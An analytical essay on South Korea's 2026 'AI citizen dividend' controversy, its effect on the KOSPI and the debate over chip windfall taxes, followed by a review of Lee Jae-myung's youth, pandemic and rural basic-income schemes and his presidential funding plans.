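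Bloomberg attributed the swings to Kim's post. It reported that investors struggled to work out what he was proposing, and that the index fell by as much as 5.1 percent, then recovered part of the loss after he explained that he meant excess tax revenue. Kang adds in *Bloomberg Says Kospi Whipsawed by 'AI Citizen Dividend' Remarks* that some investors took the post as a sign of additional taxes on chipmakers.

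The timing does not fit a simple account in which Kim's post caused the fall. Kim had published the post the night before, yet the market opened higher. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the companies with the most to lose from a tax on AI profits, both reached record share prices in early trading. Heavy selling began only at around 10 a.m. The Asia Business Daily's first report wrongly placed the fall immediately after the post. Its later analysis gives the correct order and calls the causal link uncertain.

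A better version of this explanation is that investors reacted to the English headlines. Foreign investors led the selling, and many of them would not have seen a long Korean Facebook post at night. English-language coverage came later, and its early wording was more alarming than the post. This would explain both the delay and the index's recovery after Kim's clarification. A proper test would compare price movements with the times, to the minute, of the first English headline and the clarification. If the headline came out after the selling had started, it could have made the fall worse but not caused it to begin.

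Brokers quoted by Newspim gave other explanations for the fall: overheated chip shares, the risk of conflict in the Middle East, worries about American inflation, and policy uncertainty. The United States was about to publish its consumer price index, and a high figure could have kept interest rates up. Kang Jin-hyuk, an analyst at Shinhan Investment & Securities, said that selling surged suddenly after 10 a.m. and that bargain hunters then bought because they thought the fall had gone too far (Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index closes at 7,643.15* (2026)). His account explains the rebound without Kim's clarification. The index had also risen for five days and was just below a round number, a point at which investors commonly take profits.

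Individual share prices help somewhat to choose between these explanations. If investors mainly feared a tax on chip profits, chipmakers should have fallen further than other companies. Samsung closed down 2.28 percent and SK hynix 2.39 percent, about the same as the index, but that proves little because the two companies are large enough to move the index themselves. Shares in securities firms fell further, by 6.25 percent, as did construction shares, by 5 percent, and the battery maker LG Energy Solution, by 5.34 percent. The KOSDAQ, a separate index of mostly smaller companies, lost 2.32 percent. Few of the companies in these other groups had any AI windfall to tax.

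A broad fall fits profit-taking or worry about the world economy better than fear of one particular tax. Kim's post could still have contributed, since investors might have seen the proposal as a sign that the government was turning against business in general, and closing prices don't show what happened at the morning low. Digital Today reports that the won also weakened, by 14.2 won to 1,489.2 per dollar, but this would be expected when foreigners sell shares for any reason.

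The clarification also can explain only part of the day's market moves. By the close, investors knew that Kim did not want a windfall tax, but the index was still down 2.29 percent, having started to fall again in the afternoon after its first recovery. The post, or the reporting of it, probably added to selling by nervous investors for some hours, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as the main cause.

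In its letter, the presidential office blamed Bloomberg's framing for confusing the market and hurting investor sentiment. This was an awkward position, because the office was conceding that investors had reacted to news of the proposal and disputing only who was responsible.

### The case against the proposal

The People Power Party made the dividend an issue in its campaign for the 3 June local elections. At the launch of the party's campaign in North Gyeongsang, a conservative province, Jang asked whether taking companies' earnings and redistributing them wasn't something "only a communist party would do". Park Su-young accused the presidential office of moving towards socialism.

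Ahn Do-geol, a Democratic Party lawmaker on parliament's finance committee, replied that Kim wanted rules for using a large corporate tax surplus so that the government would not spend it without a plan. He wrote that nobody was going to force companies to share their profits, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was changing the subject. Ahn was right on the facts. Every government, including conservative ones, spends tax revenue on its citizens, and doing so does not make a country communist.

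A more careful critic could object to Kim's principle instead of his funding. If the public deserves part of the chip industry's gains because the whole nation built it, the same reasoning could later justify a higher tax on the industry. Kim doesn't explain why the public's share should stop at the current rate of corporate tax. He could answer that he had asked for no increase, but later officials could still use his principle to argue for one.

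Park also asked what companies would have left to invest in a worldwide race for technological superiority if they gave their operating profit to unions and the government distributed it to all citizens. Song Eon-seok, the party's leader in parliament, warned of damage to the chip industry and capital markets. The concern about investment has some force against the bonuses that unions were demanding, which companies pay out of their own earnings, but not against the use of existing tax revenue, because a chipmaker has the same amount left to invest however the state spends the tax.

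However, the state can't spend the money it pays out as a dividend on power lines, research or training for the same industry. Park could have argued that these would do more for the country's future, without pretending that Kim was seizing profits.

For the same reason, Lee Byung-tae's complaint about shareholders' rights is a weak argument against existing taxes. Jang made a different complaint, that the people truly wronged were the public and investors who had lost money. Anyone who sold at the bottom on 12 May suffered a real loss, even if a misleading headline caused the panic.

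The charge that Kim was careless holds up better than the others because it doesn't depend on a misreading. Opposition politicians argued that a key aide should not use phrases like "excess profits" and "national dividend" when the market was sensitive, since investors could mistake even a personal view for government policy. Kim's posts had become a regular way to learn where economic policy was heading. An unnamed ruling-party official partly agreed, telling The Asia Business Daily that such posts widen the range of ideas and bring long-term questions to the public early, but that at a sensitive time a single word can look like a policy signal.

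Calling the post a personal opinion did not tell investors whether the government might adopt the idea, and events over the next two days made this harder to judge. Ellie Kim (2026), in *Presidential Office, Government Begin Review of Windfall Tax Allocation*, reported on 14 May that Kim Yong-beom had told aides to examine options for using the excess revenue. Ha Joon-kyung, who later succeeded him as policy chief, was reportedly taking part. The presidential office denied that afternoon that anyone had ordered such a review, but an official added that the government continuously discussed economic conditions and tax revenue (Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae Says Report on Using Semiconductor Windfall Tax Revenue* (2026)). Both accounts could be roughly true, since an informal request to aides is not necessarily a formal review.

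The Democratic Party did not endorse the proposal but defended it against false descriptions. Its floor spokeswoman said on 12 May that the party was not yet in a position to discuss it. Hwang Myung-sun, a member of the party's supreme council, described it as a question of fiscal policy and denied that it involved forced redistribution. Two smaller parties on the left were more receptive. Sohn Sol of the Progressive Party called a citizen dividend "worthy of serious discussion" because public infrastructure, education and labour had all supported the chip boom. The Rebuilding Korea Party, a liberal party that often sides with the government, asked for a constructive debate.

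The dispute did not visibly hurt Lee in the polls. The polling company Realmeter surveyed 2,506 adults from 11 to 15 May, the week of the controversy, and put his approval at 60.5 percent, up 0.8 points from the week before. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee's Approval Rating at 60.5%* (2026) reports a margin of error of 2 points, so the rise is best read as no change. Approval rose by 9.6 points in Daegu and North Gyeongsang, the region where Jang had made his remark about communists, though the sample for one region is small and its results vary widely. The poll measured Lee's general popularity, not whether people wanted a dividend or would have preferred to use the money to repay debt.

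### Who did want to tax or share the profits?

Few people in South Korea had proposed a specific tax on AI excess profits. The clearest case is Jung Heung-jun, the business professor who suggested a special tax to be spent within the chip industry. His plan is almost the reverse of the one foreign reports attributed to Kim, since it has the new tax but no payout to citizens. The idea was at least in circulation by June. *AI가 뒤흔드는 노동… 소득 분배·복지 체계 재설계해야* (Segye Ilbo, 2026), a newspaper article on redesigning welfare for the AI era, listed an "AI excess-profit tax" among its topics, along with a robot tax and a data dividend. President Lee also talked about possible changes to the tax system that month.

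Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker from the Rebuilding Korea Party, took a different approach in August with a set of bills responding to job losses and income gaps caused by AI. They include a levy on companies that replace people with AI, according to 이데일리's *AI로 사람 대신하면 '분담금' 낸다…이해민, AI 전환 법안 발의* (2026). Such a levy depends on whether a company replaces workers, not on how much profit it makes. A struggling call centre that switched to chatbots might have to pay, while a chipmaker with record earnings and a growing staff probably would not.

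Others wanted to share the profits without a tax. On 27 May, sixteen days after Kim's post, Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon called semiconductors a "public good" of the AI era and proposed talks on a "social solidarity wage". He argued that Samsung owed its success to the state, local communities and society as well as to its managers and workers. *Korea weighs how to use Samsung, SK hynix-driven tax windfall* (Jo, 2026) describes how the debate had spread from the state's tax revenue to the companies' own profits. The opposition therefore had some reason to fear where the argument in Kim's post might lead, even though its account of his proposal was false.

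The minister took the term from Nordic countries, and the idea is to narrow the pay gap between large companies and their smaller suppliers. Lee Jong-sun, who directs a state-run labour institute, argues that subcontractors' workers helped to produce the excess profits, so their employers should be able to afford higher wages (Jung (2026), in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*). Yang Kyung-soo, head of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, wanted to settle the matter through collective bargaining, extended to subcontracted workers. These plans would give money to workers in the supply chain but nothing to pensioners or unemployed graduates, who would be included under Kim's principle of a return to all citizens.

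Business groups resisted, and the Korea Enterprises Federation told its members that profit distribution should not be a subject of collective bargaining. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, said that current law did not let a third party decide how much one firm's workers should get. Lee Woo-young, a former head of the state's vocational training agency, regards profit as the reward for innovation and risk, and asked whether society would share excess losses too (Kim Yong-hun (2026), in *If we share excess profits, do we share excess losses too?*).

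The question about losses is a good one, because the industry had lost heavily three years earlier. A fair scheme would probably have to let companies deduct the losses of bad years from the profits of good ones before calculating the excess. Corporate tax already shares the risk partly, since the state collects less when companies earn less. Critics also asked why chips should count as public when oil refiners had kept their windfalls in earlier booms, and they doubted that anyone could define "excess" profit, a difficulty any windfall tax would face. A dividend from excess tax revenue avoids that difficulty but depends on the government's revenue forecast instead.

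Lee's ministers disagreed. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan wanted chipmakers to reinvest their profits in growth, while the presidential office said the labour minister had raised issues worth a wider debate. As a compromise, Ahn Jong-ki, a labour researcher at Korea University, suggested a voluntary scheme in which firms that raise subcontractors' pay would get advantages in public procurement, regulation and tax.

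South Korea had a similar argument in 2011, when the former prime minister Chung Un-chan proposed that large companies share part of any profit above their annual targets with their suppliers. Business groups and parts of the government objected strongly. The scheme ended up as "cooperative profit-sharing", a set of voluntary agreements that the state encouraged with incentives.

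## What basic-income payments did Lee run as mayor and governor?

Lee used the word "dividend" more than ten years before Kim's post. On 1 October 2015, as mayor of Seongnam, he announced a "youth dividend" for young adults in the city. As governor of Gyeonggi, he extended it to the whole province and renamed it a basic income. He also gave money to every resident during the pandemic, prepared a payment for farmers, and planned a trial in a rural township that began after he left office. All of these schemes used local currency.

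### Seongnam's youth dividend

Lee planned to pay 250,000 won a quarter, or 1 million won a year, to everyone aged 19 to 24 who had lived in Seongnam for at least three years. The plan had no means test or work requirement, according to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and campaigners. About 70,000 people were in that age group, and paying them all would have cost more than 60 billion won a year. The city did not have the money, so Lee started with the 11,300 who were 24 and intended to add the other ages year by year. The expansion never happened, and the limit to 24-year-olds, which Lee chose in 2015 to fit Seongnam's budget, still applies across Gyeonggi.

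Lee was already working on the payment when he heard about unconditional basic income from Kang Nam-hoon, an economist and a pioneer of the Korean basic-income movement, according to BIEN's *South Korea* pages. The money came from the city's own budget, and Lee said he had freed it up by rooting out corruption, cutting waste and taxing more fairly. No investment fund or windfall financed the payment, so it was a dividend only in the loose sense that residents received a share of their city's money.

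Lee also wanted the national government to adopt the scheme, his first dividend, and fund it through what he called "strict tax justice". BIEN gives the example of raising corporate tax from 22 to 25 percent. Kim ruled out a higher tax on companies in 2026.

President Park Geun-hye's conservative government tried to stop him. Local governments have to consult the Ministry of Health and Welfare before starting a welfare scheme, and in practice the ministry could refuse. The central government and its party called Seongnam's programmes wasteful and politically motivated. In December 2015 the government changed the rules on local subsidies so that it could cut the city's share, and the ministry asked the Supreme Court to suspend the programme. Seongnam responded by filing its own case at the Constitutional Court to defend local autonomy.

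The city went ahead in January 2016 but paid only 500,000 won a year, half of what Lee had announced. Its budget of 11.3 billion won would have covered the full 1 million won for every 24-year-old, so it seems to have withheld half during the dispute. Nearly 90 percent of those eligible collected their vouchers within a week.

*The Effects of Seongnam City's Basic Income to Youth Labor Market Performances* (2021), an article in a Korean economics journal, compares 25-year-olds in Seongnam, a year after the payments, with people of the same age in Gwacheon, Yongin and Hanam, three nearby cities that paid nothing. It uses an existing national survey of graduates from before and after the scheme began. The chance of having a job hardly differed, but graduates in Seongnam were more likely to have a regular job rather than a temporary one. They also earned more in their first job, did work that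 better matched their skills, and were more satisfied with it.

A little extra money may have let people search for longer instead of taking the first offer, but that would be a large effect for a payment of at most 1 million won. Seongnam contains Pangyo, one of the country's main technology districts, and if employers there were hiring more or paying better in those years, first jobs could have improved without the dividend. The sample also leaves out people who never went to college, who may have needed the money most.

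Kim and Mah, in *Basic Income Policy of Korea*, likewise see no clear evidence that the scheme raised employment. They judge that it did help young people with their high living costs, a more modest aim that is easier for a cash transfer to meet.

### Gyeonggi's youth basic income

On 1 April 2019, in Lee's first year as governor, the province began paying every eligible 24-year-old 250,000 won a quarter for four quarters. The scheme covered about 150,000 people in 31 cities and counties, according to BIEN, so a full year cost roughly 150 billion won. The province paid 70 percent of this and the municipalities paid the rest.

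Applicants must have lived in Gyeonggi for the past three years, or for ten years in total. Their income, assets, education and employment don't matter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A 24-Year-Old Youth Living in Seongnam and Uijeongbu Will Not Receive*.

Most of the favourable evidence comes from the province or bodies connected to it. The Gyeonggi Research Institute, which belongs to the province, surveyed recipients after the first payments in 2019 and found that 80.6 percent were satisfied, BIEN reports. The most common reason they gave was that everyone aged 24 received the payment. The preface to Basic Income Research Group's *1Q 2019 Satisfaction Survey Report on the Youth Basic Income* (2019) notes that most basic-income trials around the world are small or take place under experimental conditions. Gyeonggi's scheme avoided both limitations, but people who receive free money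 are likely to be satisfied, and a satisfaction survey can't show what the money changed.

In December 2020 the institute published a more ambitious evaluation. Yu (2021), one of the institute's researchers, describes its design in *South Korea*, an introduction to the English edition. The institute surveyed 11,335 recipients before and after the payments and compared them with 800 people who lived outside Gyeonggi. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among recipients. For example, if recipients' happiness rose by five points and the comparison group's rose by two, the method would attribute three points to the payment.

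Recipients improved on almost everything the institute measured, including happiness, mental health, exercise, diet, economic activity, use of time, attitudes to gender and equality, and "dream capital", which roughly means hope and confidence about the future.

That last result is a reason for caution, because 250,000 won a quarter seems unlikely to change someone's views on gender. Grateful recipients might instead have answered the whole questionnaire more warmly, especially as it came from the authority that was paying them. Only about 8 percent of recipients completed both surveys, and they may have been the keener ones. The comparison group lived in other regions, where jobs and rents could have changed differently. The payments may still have had some effect, but the study probably overstates its size and range.

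The institute also interviewed 42 recipients, individually and in groups, who were more critical. According to BIEN's *The Gyeonggi Youth Basic Income* (2021), a summary of the report, they questioned whether the payment should be called "basic" when it fell so far short of covering basic needs. They could not plan around it because it stopped after a year. Several nonetheless liked the idea of a larger, permanent basic income, which they thought would let them start over or try something new without fear of failing.

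Supporters of basic income predict that money without a work requirement frees people to do things other than wage labour. *Analyzing the effect of youth basic income on recipients' entrepreneurship*, a Korean journal article, used a natural experiment to test this among 24-year-old students at a university on the border between Gyeonggi and Seoul. Only students who lived on the Gyeonggi side could get the payment. The researchers used home address as an instrumental variable, which isolated differences in receipt that came from where students lived rather than from who chose to apply. The payment made no statistically significant difference to whether students intended to start a business or try something new.

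The comparison is much closer than the institute's because it is between classmates. But the two groups may have differed in wealth, since families choose where to live and housing in Seoul is expensive. A sample from one university could also miss a modest effect. The researchers warn against concluding that basic income doesn't work, because the payment was small and brief, local currency limited what students could buy, and little time had passed. These are equally good reasons not to treat the scheme as proof that basic income does work.

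The youth payment's fate depended largely on who ran each city. In late 2022 Seongnam's council, controlled by the People Power Party, left the payment out of the 2023 budget. It restored the money in January 2023, but the province had already removed its 70 percent share. The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Province-Seongnam City Conflict Leaves Only 'Basic Income' Unreceived* (2023) describes what followed. Seongnam used its 30 percent to pay 8,496 young people for the first quarter, then ran short. The council voted to abolish the scheme from January 2024, and the province, citing that vote and its own poor finances, refused to send the 7 billion won it would have owed. On the day applications opened for the third quarter, the province told recipients in a message that there was no budget for Seongnam, and the city sent them another blaming the province.

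Lee was no longer governor when the province withheld the money, but his party still held the office. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Dong-yeon "I will prepare improvement measures for Youth Basic Income* reports that Kim, Lee's successor, promised in June 2023 to improve the youth payment. Kim did not think the payment met the tests of a basic income.

The scheme continued after Lee left office, and the payment has now lasted ten years in some form. In March 2026, Seongnam, which introduced the payment, and Goyang were the only two of the 31 municipalities not taking part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Preliminary Goyang Mayor Candidate Myeong Jaeseong Declares "Immediate Restoration*. Candidates for mayor in both cities were promising to bring it back. In April, Paju was paying 4,174 people for the first quarter of the year (The Asia Business Daily's *Paju City to Distribute Q1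 Youth Basic Income to 4,174 24-Year-Olds* (2026)).

### The disaster basic income

In April 2020, early in the pandemic, Gyeonggi gave 100,000 won to each of its 13.6 million residents. It was the first of the country's provinces and largest cities to pay everyone. Applications opened on 9 April, and by 20 April more than 5.6 million people, 41.5 percent of those eligible, had applied, according to Lee Young-gyu's *Gyeonggi Disaster Basic Income 'Smooth Sailing'... Strong Response to 'Illegal Kkang'*. The province at first left out foreign residents, then admitted some of them, including people who had moved to South Korea to marry. It paid each resident another 100,000 won in early 2021.

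Because the payments were universal, each round cost about 1.36 trillion won, nine times the yearly cost of the youth payment, even though each person received a tenth as much.

The national government soon made its own payment, and Taipei Times credits Lee's handouts with helping to push it to act. The national scheme paid by household, giving 400,000 won to someone living alone, 600,000 to two people, 800,000 to three and 1 million to four or more, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean Cabinet approves universal cash grant amid controversy*. A family of five therefore got 200,000 won per member, half what a person living alone received. Gyeonggi paid individuals, so the same family received five times as much as a person living alone, and in this respect Lee's payment was closer to a basic income than the national one.

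Lee defended such payments mainly as support for the economy. "The capitalist system could fall apart if consumption and demand aren't supported," he told an interviewer in October 2020. It is hard to establish whether the April 2020 handout raised consumption. Everyone in Gyeonggi was eligible at the same time, so the province had no untreated group, and the national money arrived before the effects of the provincial money could have worn off. Spending would also have recovered somewhat as people's fear of infection eased. The best test would compare shops in Gyeonggi with shops in other provinces during the few weeks between the two payments, though it would have to allow for differences in infections and for relief from other local governments.

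By the autumn, Lee led some polls for the next presidential election. Rory Green, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, thought heavy public spending was "certainly helping his popularity".

Critics called this buying votes. This criticism grew in August 2021, when the national government excluded the richest 12 percent from its fifth round of relief and Lee decided to pay them from Gyeonggi's funds. He was still governor while seeking his party's presidential nomination. Jeon reports in *Lee Jae-myung Faces Intense Criticism from Both Parties* that rivals in his own party joined the opposition in attacking him because the parties had negotiated the cut-off together.

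Lee's decision was consistent with universality, but his rivals' objection about fairness between regions was reasonable. A wealthy family in Gyeonggi would receive money that an equally wealthy family in another province would not, only because Gyeonggi's governor had the budget and the wish to pay. The vote-buying charge is weaker as a criticism of Lee in particular. President Moon Jae-in's government faced the same accusation when it announced the first national payment 12 days before a general election, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'250,000 Won for All Citizens' Proposed by Lee Jae-myung*.

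### Farmers and the township of Cheongsan

Lee next turned to farmers. In May 2020, Lee Young-gyu reported in *Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Income' Expanded* that the province was considering paying each farmer 50,000 won a month, or 600,000 won a year. Gyeonggi had a farming population of about 296,000, so the cost could have reached 178 billion won a year.

Gyeonggi paid its farmers' allowance to each farmer separately, whatever their property or income. Other local governments already had such allowances but paid them to farming households, usually in one payment to the head of the household, even when two or three people worked the land. The province hoped to start in the second half of 2020, and by June 2022 the payment existed alongside the rural trial.

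At the same time, Lee tried to give all these schemes a common legal basis. The province and its assembly drafted an ordinance that provided for a basic income for all residents and required the governor to draw up a plan for it every five years. Until then, the assembly had needed to amend an ordinance for each new payment. Sceptics asked where the "astronomical" sums would come from. Lee answered that South Korea's welfare spending, as a share of its economy, was only about half the average for rich countries, so it had room to spend more. That argument applies less to a province than to a national government, because a province has few taxes of its own to raise.

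Payments to farmers go only to people in one occupation, and the province wanted to test something closer to a real basic income. It decided to pay everyone in one rural township. Cities Today reported that, while Lee was governor, the province had committed 2.7 billion won and was preparing the legislation.

Lee resigned on 25 October 2021 to run for president. On 28 December the province chose Cheongsan-myeon, a township in Yeoncheon County near the border with North Korea, by lot from four candidate sites. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi-do Launches Nation's First 'Rural Basic Income'... Cheongsan-myeon, Yeoncheon-gun Selected*, all 3,880 people who actually lived there, including foreigners, were to get 150,000 won a month for five years from about March 2022. At that rate a family of four would receive 7.2 million won a year and the trial would cost about 7 billion won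 a year, so the first 2.7 billion won would have lasted less than five months.

People who moved to Cheongsan during the trial could also claim the money. The province allowed this because it wanted to attract residents as well as improve life for existing ones and revive local trade, according to Lee Young-gyu's *Gyeonggi-do Launches Nation's First 'Rural Basic Income' Initiative*.

The Asia Business Daily's *Yeoncheon County to Receive "Rural Basic Income" for Two Years* says the trial "proved its effectiveness" in life satisfaction, social interaction and population growth. It also wrongly places the start of the trial in Lee's term, an error of several months. "Proved" is too strong. Population growth is close to guaranteed when a township offers 1.8 million won a year to anyone who moves in, and it is weak evidence unless we know where the newcomers came from. People who moved from the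 next township would not have added to Yeoncheon's population.

Results from the later national trial in ten counties, which uses the same rule for newcomers, support this caution. Shim Jae-heon and Kim Sang-hyo of the Korea Rural Economic Institute found in August 2026 that more than four-fifths of the population gain came within three months of the announcement, before any money arrived. They do not claim that the trial caused the gain.

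Drawing lots was a good start for an experiment because it stopped officials from picking the most promising place. The province also planned to survey residents before the first payment. But with only one township receiving money, a new factory or a closed army base could change the results as much as the basic income did. The township's small size does help, because almost everyone there receives the money, so an effect on local shops should be easier to notice than in a city where only the 24-year-olds do.

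Much of the supporting evidence so far is anecdotal. A Cheongsan resident in his seventies told The Asia Business Daily that people spend the money on farm supplies and in restaurants, so it circulates in the village. A restaurant owner from a neighbouring town said that trade in Cheongsan had become livelier. Both accounts are plausible, but neither person would be able to tell whether the trade had come from elsewhere.

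FFTC, an agricultural research centre in Taiwan, says the Cheongsan trial influenced the national pilot by showing that a local government could manage monthly payments to every resident in local currency. All of Yeoncheon County has since joined that pilot.

### Why pay in local currency?

Lee said vouchers would boost Seongnam's economy. Recipients could spend them at shops, restaurants, petrol stations and car parks in the city. Twenty-six local merchants' associations welcomed the youth dividend in 2016, giving Lee allies with no particular interest in basic income.

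Some recipients interviewed by the Gyeonggi institute said the currency had led them to rediscover their own neighbourhood. Others would rather have had cash, and some people began selling their vouchers for cash at a discount, a practice known as *kkang*. They accepted the discount because the spending restriction made the vouchers worth less to them than cash. The province was threatening action against *kkang* within days of opening the disaster payment.

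A local currency can fail to bring shops new business. Suppose a young woman already spends 100,000 won a month in small local shops. When she receives 80,000 won in vouchers, she can spend those first and save 80,000 won of her own money or spend it online. The shops take in her vouchers but sell no more than before. They gain only if she spends more in total or shifts some of her spending to them from a supermarket or another city.

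When a recipient moves her spending from another city to her own, her city gains and its neighbour loses. Seongnam could therefore gain when it alone made such payments. Once all 31 municipalities in Gyeonggi made them, much of that advantage would have cancelled out, leaving mainly a shift in spending from large shops to small ones. That shift may still be worthwhile if the aim is to keep small shops alive, but it is different from economic growth.

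Early claims of success did not separate these effects. Seongnam expected spending through its vouchers to rise 65 percent in 2016, to 22 billion won, but a good part of that increase of nearly 9 billion would have been new vouchers the city was handing out. Kang, the economist who had introduced Lee to basic income, estimated that Seongnam's welfare programmes would create 207 jobs, but that was a forecast by a supporter.

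The most widely quoted figure is a 45 percent rise in small businesses' sales, which BIEN takes from a report on Gyeonggi's youth basic income. This cannot be true of small businesses in general. The youth payment puts about 150 billion won a year into a province of 13.6 million people, or roughly 11,000 won per resident. If each resident normally spent only 100,000 won a month in small shops, the payment would raise those shops' sales by less than 1 percent, even if all of it were extra spending. The figure must refer to something much narrower, such as shops that took many vouchers, or include growth that had other causes.

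The claim has also changed as it spread. Yang (2025), in *South Korea's UBI President is a Green Light*, an article for a Canadian group that campaigns for basic income, says that revenue rose 45 percent at businesses accepting Gyeonggi's local currency. The result was about vouchers for 24-year-olds, but because it appears directly after a description of the pandemic payments, many readers took it to be about relief for the whole population.

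### How close did they come to a basic income?

All of these schemes paid individuals regardless of income. None paid in cash or provided enough to live on. They differed in who could claim and for how long.

| Scheme | Who receives it | Amount per person | How long it lasts | What the recipient must do or be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seongnam youth dividend | Residents aged 24 | 500,000 won a year in 2016 (1 million planned) | One year | Three years' residence |
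| Gyeonggi youth basic income | Residents aged 24 | 1 million won a year | One year | Three years' residence, or ten in total |
| Disaster basic income | All residents, with some foreigners excluded at first | 100,000 won a round | One-off rounds | Live in Gyeonggi |
| Farmers' basic income | Farmers | 600,000 won a year, as planned in 2020 | Continuing | Work as a farmer |
| Cheongsan trial | Everyone in one township | 1.8 million won a year | Five years | Actually live there |

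The disaster payment was the most universal of them, but it had no regular schedule, so it was an emergency grant although it was called a basic income. The youth payments are regular but stop at the next birthday or soon after, so recipients found it hard to plan with them. The farmers' payment has something like a work requirement, since farmers who stop farming lose it.

Cheongsan comes closest to a basic income because it pays everyone in the community every month, for long enough that people can make decisions based on it. It is also the only one of these schemes that Lee never ran himself. Paying its rate to all 13.6 million people in Gyeonggi would cost about 24.5 trillion won a year, or 18 times as much as one round of the disaster payment.

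## What basic income did Lee promise as a presidential candidate, and who was to pay for it?

Lee promised a national basic income in his campaigns for the 2017 and 2022 elections but left it out of the campaign he won in 2025. The fullest version, from July 2021, would have paid every citizen 1 million won a year, and people aged 19 to 29 twice that. It would have cost about 59 trillion won a year. Lee expected to get 50 trillion won of this by rearranging the budget and cutting tax breaks. Landowners and carbon emitters would have paid for the rest and for any later increase.

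### The dividends of 2017

Lee entered the presidential race in January 2017, while he was mayor of Seongnam, and proposed extending his youth dividend nationwide. Gangsoo Jun, an economist on his policy team, set out the plan in an article for BIEN.

Most of the money would have gone to everyone under 30, everyone aged 65 or over, farmers, fishers and people with disabilities, who would each have received 1 million won a year. Lee put the cost of these payments at 28 trillion won, which implies about 28 million recipients, more than half the population. That sum was about 7 percent of the national budget, and he thought he could cover it by tightening central government spending.

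He also promised a "land dividend" of 300,000 won a year to every citizen, funded by a new tax on landholding. The tax would raise 15.5 trillion won, which matches the cost of paying 51.7 million people. A 25-year-old or a pensioner would have received 1.3 million won a year in all, and a 40-year-old office worker only the land dividend.

Jun gives two reasons for the plan: the state must make sure that citizens are free in practice, and land, natural resources, the environment and knowledge are common property. If land belongs to everyone, a payment from a land tax is a return to its owners, so "dividend" suits it better than "welfare". This reasoning does not apply to the 28 trillion won from the ordinary budget. Jun also cites Article 122 of the constitution, which lets the state restrict land use for the sake of balanced development. But a power to regulate land does not make it common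 property, so the case for the dividend was more moral than legal.

### The plan of 22 July 2021

By the next campaign, Lee was governor of Gyeonggi and the front-runner for his party's nomination. Koo's *Lee Jae-myung* reproduces the full statement announcing Lee's basic-income pledge. He promised everyone one payment of 250,000 won in 2023, the amount per person that a family of four had received in the first national pandemic relief, and at least four such payments a year by the end of the five-year term. The roughly 7 million people aged 19 to 29 would get another 1 million won a year from the start. The eventual goal was 500,000 won a month, equal to the living allowance that the state pays its poorest citizens.

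| Stage | Everyone, per year | Ages 19 to 29, per year in total | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 250,000 won | 1.25 million won | 20 trillion won |
| By the end of the term | 1 million won | 2 million won | 59 trillion won |
| Long-term goal | 6 million won | Not stated | 310 trillion won |

South Korea has about 51.7 million people, so giving each person 1 million won a year would cost about 52 trillion won, and the extra youth payment would add 7 trillion. Heo notes in *National Basic Income of 1 Million KRW per Year for All Citizens* that the total was more than the 53 trillion won the country spent on defence in 2021.

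Lee planned to pay the entire basic income in local currency. He defended it mainly as a way to raise consumption, as he had his pandemic payments. He believed the economy had plenty of money to invest but too few places to invest it, because households were not spending enough. He expected new technology to make this worse by destroying jobs.

The order of the stages came from a theory about why South Koreans resisted higher taxes. They paid less tax than people in most rich countries and received less welfare, and Lee blamed distrust, arguing that people who get little from the state refuse to pay it more. The economist Kang Nam-hoon, by then one of Lee's campaign advisers, called this a vicious circle in an interview for *Lee Jae-myung's universal basic income would change South Korean society* (Ko, 2022). He proposed paying people first, without a tax rise, and asking them for more tax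 once they had felt the benefit.

Lee cited two public deliberations in Gyeonggi as evidence that people could be persuaded. Support for basic income was 50 percent before the discussions and 79 percent after them. But the province ran both the discussions and the payments, and most voters would never spend a weekend studying the subject. Ko reports a national poll from January 2022 in which 60.7 percent of people in their twenties opposed a universal basic income, although they stood to receive the most. Kang attributed their opposition to dislike of Lee.

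### Where the money would come from

Lee listed his sources in the order in which he meant to use them.

| Source | Promised yield per year |
|---|---|
| Budget savings, new priorities and growth in revenue | Over 25 trillion won |
| Fewer tax breaks | Over 25 trillion won |
| Land tax of 1 percent | About 50 trillion won |
| Carbon tax of 50,000 won a tonne | About 30 trillion won |
| Carbon tax of 80,000 won a tonne or more | 64 trillion won |
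| Data tax, robot tax and other later taxes | No figure |

The 25 trillion won in budget savings alone would have covered the first year. This was less than 5 percent of a 558 trillion won budget, but Lee did not name the programmes he would cut. He also counted the budget's natural growth above inflation as part of the savings. Other programmes would have needed that money too, and health and pension costs were rising as the population aged.

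Moon put the value of the tax breaks at 59.5 trillion won a year in *Lee Jae-myung Advances to Presidential Election... 'Basic Income Controversy' Inevitable*. Lee would have had to abolish nearly half of them. Ending a tax break raises taxes for whoever was using it, so the claim that basic income could begin without higher taxes was true only of the first stage.

The savings and tax breaks totaled 50 trillion won, about 9 trillion short of the full cost. A small land or carbon tax could have filled the gap. The rates Lee proposed would have raised several times that much, and he said that if the public agreed, his government could pay more than one and a half times what he had pledged.

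His carbon tax figures are not quite consistent. Raising 30 trillion won at 50,000 won a tonne implies a tax on 600 million tonnes of emissions. At 80,000 won a tonne, the same emissions would raise 48 trillion won, not 64 trillion, which would need a rate of about 107,000 won. Jo reports in *Taxes and more taxes to make Lee's vision real* that in October 2021 his campaign quoted a yield of up to 100 trillion won at $150 a tonne, which is consistent with 600 million tonnes.

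A carbon tax is also an awkward way to fund a permanent payment because its purpose is to reduce emissions. If companies halved their emissions, the tax would raise half as much, unless the government kept raising the rate. Lee planned to spend part of the revenue on helping industry adapt, so only the rest would have gone to citizens.

He gave less detail on the robot tax and the data tax, the two closest to the later debate about AI. Jo describes the first as a charge on machines and AI devices to make up for lost jobs, and the second as a charge on companies that profit from data, including personal information. Neither had a rate or a revenue estimate. Lee planned both for the long term, along with a general tax earmarked for basic income.

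### How a shared land tax leaves most people better off

Lee claimed that 80 to 90 percent of citizens would get back more from the land tax than they paid. The arithmetic behind this is sound but limited. If a 1 percent tax raised 50 trillion won and the money were shared equally among 51.7 million people, each person would get about 970,000 won a year, and a family of four would get 3.87 million.

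- A family that rents and owns no land pays nothing and gains 3.87 million won.
- A family whose home stands on land worth 200 million won pays 2 million and gains 1.87 million.
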